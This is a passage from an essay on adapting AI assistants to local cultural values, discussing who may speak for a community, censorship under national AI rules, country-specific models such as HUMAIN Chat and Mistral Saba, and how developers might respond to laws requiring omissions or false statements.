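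This works well for corruption, but part of the evidence doesn't fit the argument. People who say the use of connections is widespread may still disapprove of it, as in the office where applicants ask relatives to move their files up. The survey therefore doesn't necessarily show a bad preference that developers need to resist.

Kazeev and Phan answer two further objections. The first is that their approach is undemocratic. They reply that majorities have often supported exclusion, and that ordinary training on ratings reflects the views of whichever raters the developer paid. The second is that their constraints are Western. They reply that each constraint can be tested against something other than opinion. For example, a tester can compare a factual claim with the facts, whatever people in the country believe.

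The approach resolves less of the two women's cases than it first seems to. Some people sincerely hope for a society in which children are born only to married parents, and that hope is as much an aspiration as equality is. The constraints also don't include a list of individual rights. The paper uses "lawfulness" mainly to mean that officials apply rules predictably and to everyone alike, and a law that requires every woman to get a male relative's consent can meet that standard. The honesty constraint would help Mariam more, because the agent could not tell her that no exception exists if one does.

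### Who may speak for a community

An agency that wants to follow a community's values or aspirations needs someone to say what those are. Governments usually claim this role, and their case is reasonable, because they can make rules that apply to everyone and people know whom to blame. But a government is also a party to many of these disputes, and it may prefer to present what is convenient for it as a cultural value.

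Clergy can speak with authority about a religion's teaching where they agree on it, but this doesn't entitle them to speak for people outside the religion, or for believers who think a passport office shouldn't concern itself with sin. An elected parliament has a better claim to bind everyone, though it can represent only the people who are allowed to vote. In the UAE, for example, a selected group of citizens elects half of the 40 members of the Federal National Council. The council is mainly advisory, and foreign residents have no vote.

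Surveys reach more people than parliamentary debates do, but they record quick answers, often to questions respondents have never had to face. Citizens' panels try to correct this by giving ordinary people time and evidence. Wa Nkongolo describes a proposal called "Public Constitutional AI", in which citizens' assemblies would help write the principles that AI systems must follow. In a similar small-scale exercise in 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to suggest and vote on rules for a chatbot, then trained a model on the result.

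Ireland is a better test of whether a panel can handle a moral conflict. In 2017, an assembly of 99 citizens heard evidence on abortion and recommended making the law much more liberal. Catholic bishops disagreed, and 78 per cent of the population had described themselves as Catholic in the 2016 census. In the 2018 referendum, 66 per cent voted to remove the constitutional ban. The assembly's recommendation matched the public's view better than an estimate based on religious affiliation would have, and the referendum gave the result an authority that the assembly alone could not.

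Random selection can still miss the people most affected. If one adult in 100 is an unmarried mother, a panel of 100 has about a 37 per cent chance of including none. Organisers can reserve places for them or take their evidence privately, since few women in Hana's position would want to speak in public.

Different bodies can handle different questions. A panel is well suited to advise on the wording of an assistant's reply about unmarried parents, scholars can check what the assistant reports about their religion, and a legislature should decide who needs whose consent. Neither the panel nor the legislature should be able to remove Hana's right to register her child by vote, because a rights floor is meant to protect her when the majority disagrees.

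### Censorship and foreign defaults

A government that speaks for its community may also use "cultural values" to silence part of it. China's interim rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services to uphold "core socialist values". They ban incitement to overthrow the state in the same list as violence and ethnic hatred. Many people would support some of these bans, which makes it easier to include the others. A phrase such as the Saudi principles' "fundamental cultural values" also has no fixed limit, so one official could use it to ask for polite Arabic and another to remove an answer about how women can challenge a guardian.

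Those who want local values in AI reply, with good reason, that a model without them isn't neutral. A foreign company has already decided how the model answers questions about marriage, religion and authority, and people in Amman or Riyadh had no say in it. If their governments aren't allowed to change the model, the company's choices stand. A company may also restrict lawful speech for commercial reasons and call this safety.

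Developers increasingly offer country-specific AI systems in response to these conflicts. In August 2025, the Saudi state-backed company HUMAIN launched HUMAIN Chat, which runs on the Saudi model ALLaM. HUMAIN promoted it as fluent in Arabic dialects and in Islamic culture and values. The company's publicity focused on these strengths and on local control, with less about limits on what a government may ask the system to hide. The French company Mistral took a narrower approach with its 2025 model Saba, which it trained on texts from the Middle East and South Asia and promoted mainly for its knowledge of the region's languages and culture.

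OpenAI announced its OpenAI for Countries programme in May 2025, offering versions of ChatGPT adapted to a country's language and culture. The UAE was its first partner. The National reported that, in the month Mira launched, Abu Dhabi and OpenAI signed agreements covering government, investment, food and education, though its report does not mention a separate version of the model.

The September 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, rules out their use for persecution or mass surveillance in any deployment. For ChatGPT and its other consumer products, OpenAI also promises to be open about significant changes and says that localisation should not override the document's more important rules, except to comply with the law. A government that wanted to censor answers would start with that exception. The promises about consumer products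 might also not cover an assistant that a ministry builds on OpenAI's technology, since it might not count as one of the company's own products.

Kazeev and Phan distinguish between laws that require a model to leave something out and laws that require it to say something false. A developer can comply with the first kind by omitting as little as possible and telling the user that the law has affected the answer. If the law forbids even that notice, the developer can publish a general description of what it removes in each country. When a government demands false statements, the model can sometimes decline to discuss the subject. If the law also forbids silence, the developer has to obey or leave the market.

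A ministry can check a country-specific version by asking it and the general version the same 200 questions and having independent lawyers explain every difference in the answers. If Mariam asks who can overrule her brother, the local version should give a better answer than the general one, because it can name the right court in her own dialect. If it leaves out the court, it withholds her own country's law from her, and the ministry can't defend that as respect for her culture.
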